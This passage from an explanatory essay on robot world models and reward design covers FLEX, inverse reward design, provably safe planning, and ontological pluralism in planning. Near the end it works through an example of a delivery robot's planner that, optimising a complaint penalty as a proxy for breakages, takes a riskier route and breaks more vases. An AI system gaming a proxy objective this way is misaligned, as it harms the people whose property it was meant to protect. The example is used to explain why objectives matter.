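The method leaves things out, so it can create the omission a designer wants to avoid. If GPT-4 judges a vase irrelevant to delivering a parcel, the vase disappears from the robot's input. The tests provide little evidence about this risk, because the instructions for tasks with obstacles named the obstacle, as in "sweep the block without touching the pan". Peng and colleagues also tried a more cautious version that kept the original image alongside the masked one.

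A successor from October 2026, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), lets people correct the list as the robot works. Suppose a user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The system, called FLEX, can add distance from the laptop as a feature, generalise it to all electronic devices, and mask a feature that no longer seems relevant, such as distance from a bowl. The researchers compared it with a system that only adds features, one that starts with a long list and only masks, and a single unstructured request to a language model. These are some of the scores from a grid world, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst:

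| Method | Needs adding | Needs generalising | Needs masking | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Only adds | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Only masks | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Single request | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The 12 participants in a study rated FLEX significantly better than both single-operation systems at understanding their intent. But the researchers had fixed the true preference for each task, so masking something outside that preference would not have lowered the score. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which works less well for unusual preferences. For example, if the resident wants the robot to avoid one mug because it belonged to their grandmother, it would be wrong to generalise to all crockery.

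A robot can also take the initiative by asking for help. Suppose the resident guides it past the vase at distances of 10, 60 and then 35 centimetres. The resident may not care about the distance, or may have been concentrating on something else. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot respond to such variation by naming the feature it is uncertain about and requesting demonstrations that take that feature into account.

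In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. The gain is small, and the explanation always named the right feature, which a robot in actual use might not do. The robot also chooses its questions from a list of candidate features, so it can't ask about loose floorboards if they aren't on the list.

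### Caution about unfamiliar features

A robot may encounter a vase before anyone has taught it about vases. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that it should treat its written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that express what the designer wants, and $\tilde{M}$ the environment the designer had in mind. The method assumes that

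$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[w^{*\top} f(\xi) \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}]\big)$$

where $f(\xi)$ lists the features of the path $\xi$ that the robot would take in that environment. A designer is therefore likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour there, but the reward may be wrong about anything the environment didn't contain.

Suppose the designer wrote the delivery robot's reward for offices without vases. Whether a broken vase is worth $-20$, 0 or $+20$, the robot would behave the same way in those offices, so the written reward gives no reason to prefer any of these values. If they were equally likely beforehand, they still are when the robot enters the flat:

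| Value of a broken vase | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| $-20$ | $-14$ | $-6$ |
| 0 | $-4$ | $-6$ |
| $+20$ | $+6$ | $-6$ |
| Average | $-4$ | $-6$ |

A planner that maximises the average still takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. If the planner compares the routes' worst cases, $-14$ and $-6$, it takes the long route. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists other ways to be cautious, such as comparing each state's reward with that of some baseline features.

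A model that represents only position never predicts a breakage, so the planner has no uncertainty to guard against and takes the short route. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise assumes that someone has written the features by hand or another technique has learned them.

The planner doesn't need a named category, however. In one version of the experiment, a simulated robot had to avoid lava although its designer had built no lava detector. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the robot avoided the lava, whose raw observations differed statistically from those of grass and dirt. It couldn't have avoided lava that produced the same readings as dirt. The same caution could make a robot avoid a harmless new doormat until somebody told it that doormats are safe.

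### Proving that a plan is safe

Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger assurance than caution can provide. Their verifier would prove that a system always meets its safety specification, or put an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. They argue that tests alone can't provide this assurance. A driverless car might complete a million safe miles and then become less safe because human drivers got used to it and drove more aggressively around it.

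The proof applies to the world model. Let $N(s,a)$ be the set of situations that could really follow action $a$, and $M(\phi(s),a)$ the set of abstract states that the model allows. Suppose the verifier proves that $M(\phi(s),a)$ contains no unsafe state. This guarantees safety in the world if

$$\phi(s') \in M(\phi(s),a) \quad \text{for every } s' \in N(s,a)$$

and if the abstract state $\phi(s')$ is enough to determine whether $s'$ is unsafe. A proof inside the model can't establish either condition. The symbolic planner's proof that the vase would survive, for example, was valid, but its model was wrong.

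Any relevant omission in the model carries over to the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues address this problem by requiring the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also over-approximate these effects, allowing for more outcomes than could really happen. They also allow a guarantee to rest on several world models instead of one.

Over-approximation can protect things that a robot can't recognise. If the robot's model treats every object beside the path as fragile, a proof of safety will always require the long route. The firm loses time in corridors that contain only boxes, but no vases break. However, somebody has to think of fragility first, and the same model might still allow the robot to shut the cat in the bedroom.

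The requirement answers the criticism well, but the hardest work is showing that a model meets it. Still, tests have the same weakness, because a robot tested only in corridors without vases would pass. An explicit model at least gives people a list of assumptions to challenge, and incomplete theories can be very useful. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

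Guaranteed safety for systems that act in open environments is still a research programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes it among promising directions but calls the necessary world models "challenging to construct".

### The case for ontological pluralism

All these repairs depend on someone's judgement about what belongs on the list. If Ludwig is right that choices of ontology depend on values, it matters who makes that judgement. Mushkani (2026) argues in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* that a system can offer many answers, or serve people with varied preferences, and still impose one set of categories on everyone it serves.

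Mushkani calls the danger "ontological flattening". It occurs when a system reduces a contested concept to a fixed category or measure, hides the disagreement, and gives the people affected no way to revise the result. A simplified category is still acceptable if its designers limit its scope, explain it, and record known objections, and if people can appeal against it.

In one of Mushkani's examples, a project on images of public spaces began with 634 concepts from participants. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. People then compared pairs of images, and the project used majority votes to train an image generator. Many comparisons in the later evaluation were neutral. A neutral answer might mean that two designs were equally good, that people disagreed, or that a photograph couldn't show what mattered, and a single preference score would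 not distinguish between these cases.

Haghighi and colleagues make a similar point about training language models on human feedback. Evaluators usually choose from a limited set of responses, so they can reject an assumption only if at least one response avoids it.

The evidence for pluralism is still limited. Mushkani presents the three examples as illustrations, and they all come from related projects about urban spaces. Nobody has yet shown that the proposed method for auditing such projects improves decisions. The argument for pluralism is stronger than the evidence, because people can't express a preference about something that a system has no way to record.

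### Experts, consultation and parallel models

Suppose a council uses an automated planner to decide whether to remove the benches from a narrow shopping street. One world model represents the street as a route and predicts delays to people walking along it. The other also represents people who need to rest on the way and would stay at home if the benches were gone.

| Hours lost per day | Remove benches | Keep benches |
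|---|---|---|
| Delay to people walking | 10 | 14 |
| Missed outings | 8 | 0 |
| Total in the route model | 10 | 14 |
| Total in the wider model | 18 | 14 |

Removing the benches ranks higher in the route model, while keeping them ranks higher in the wider model. Both models predict the same walking delays, and measurements in the street might confirm these exactly. When people stay at home, the pavement is less crowded, which makes the route model's result look better. The wider model's ranking also depends on a value judgement, because removal would rank higher there too if an hour of missed outings counted for less than half an hour of delay.

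The council could let a traffic engineer choose the model. This is quick, and experts know about causes that other people miss. But knowledge of traffic doesn't settle how much a missed outing matters, and an engineer who usually measures delays may not think of people who never reach the street.

Consulting residents could reveal the missing group, provided the council reaches people who stay at home and asks them before it fixes the categories. Mushkani distinguishes consultation, which lets people speak, from delegated authority, which lets them make a defined decision, and from the power to pause or veto a project. Mushkani also recommends paying people for their time and requiring officials to respond to objections. Animals can't take part, so somebody would have to speak for them and might misjudge their interests.

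If the council runs both models, it can act quickly on plans that rate well in both and see where the choice of categories changes the result. Running two models costs more than running one, and comparing them won't reveal the omission if both leave out the street traders. The council still has to choose when their results differ. Mushkani suggests provisional decisions, with published reasons, a record of dissent and conditions for reopening the question. Some categories should be left out even if people propose them, such as a measure of safety that counts the presence of marginalised people as a danger.

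These procedures work best together. Residents can identify harms, engineers can test whether a model predicts them, and comparing parallel models can show which disagreements affect the plan. A named person or body must still have the authority to decide. For one robot in one flat, a conversation between the resident and the firm may be enough.

### What a richer model costs

Adding variables takes more data and computation. Merker and colleagues' method calculates a probability for every set of features that a person might have neglected. Four features give 16 sets, eight give 256 and thirty give more than a billion. The researchers therefore use a language model to shorten the list, which brings back the risk of leaving out something important.

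Adding inputs can also make learning less reliable. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together, because the network picked up accidental correlations between them. In FLEX's tests, the competing systems got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features over a series of corrections.

False alarms add up as well. Suppose a robot checks each route for 50 independent hazards, and each check wrongly raises an alarm 1% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm on a safe route is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. Engineers can make each check less sensitive, but then the robot will miss more real hazards.

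Adding variables to a model can also reduce privacy. A model that records heirlooms, daily routines and who is at home would be much more useful to a burglar than a map of free and blocked floor, which reveals fairly little about the resident. The council's wider model needs information about who is too frail to walk far, although an anonymous survey might be enough. A designer can therefore have a good reason to leave out a variable that would improve predictions.

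A planner may also use a new prediction in a way nobody intended. Suppose the delivery firm's objective subtracts 20 for each complaint instead of penalising breakages. If the model assumes that every breakage leads to a complaint, the short route scores $-14$ and the robot takes the long one. The engineers then add the resident's routine to the model so that the robot can avoid bumping into people. The improved model predicts that only one breakage in ten leads to a complaint at night, so the short route now scores $-4 - 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 20 = -5$. The long route still scores $-6$, so the robot starts taking the short route at night and breaks more vases than it did with the cruder model. Because the model represents breakages separately from complaints, the firm can correct this by penalising breakages directly.
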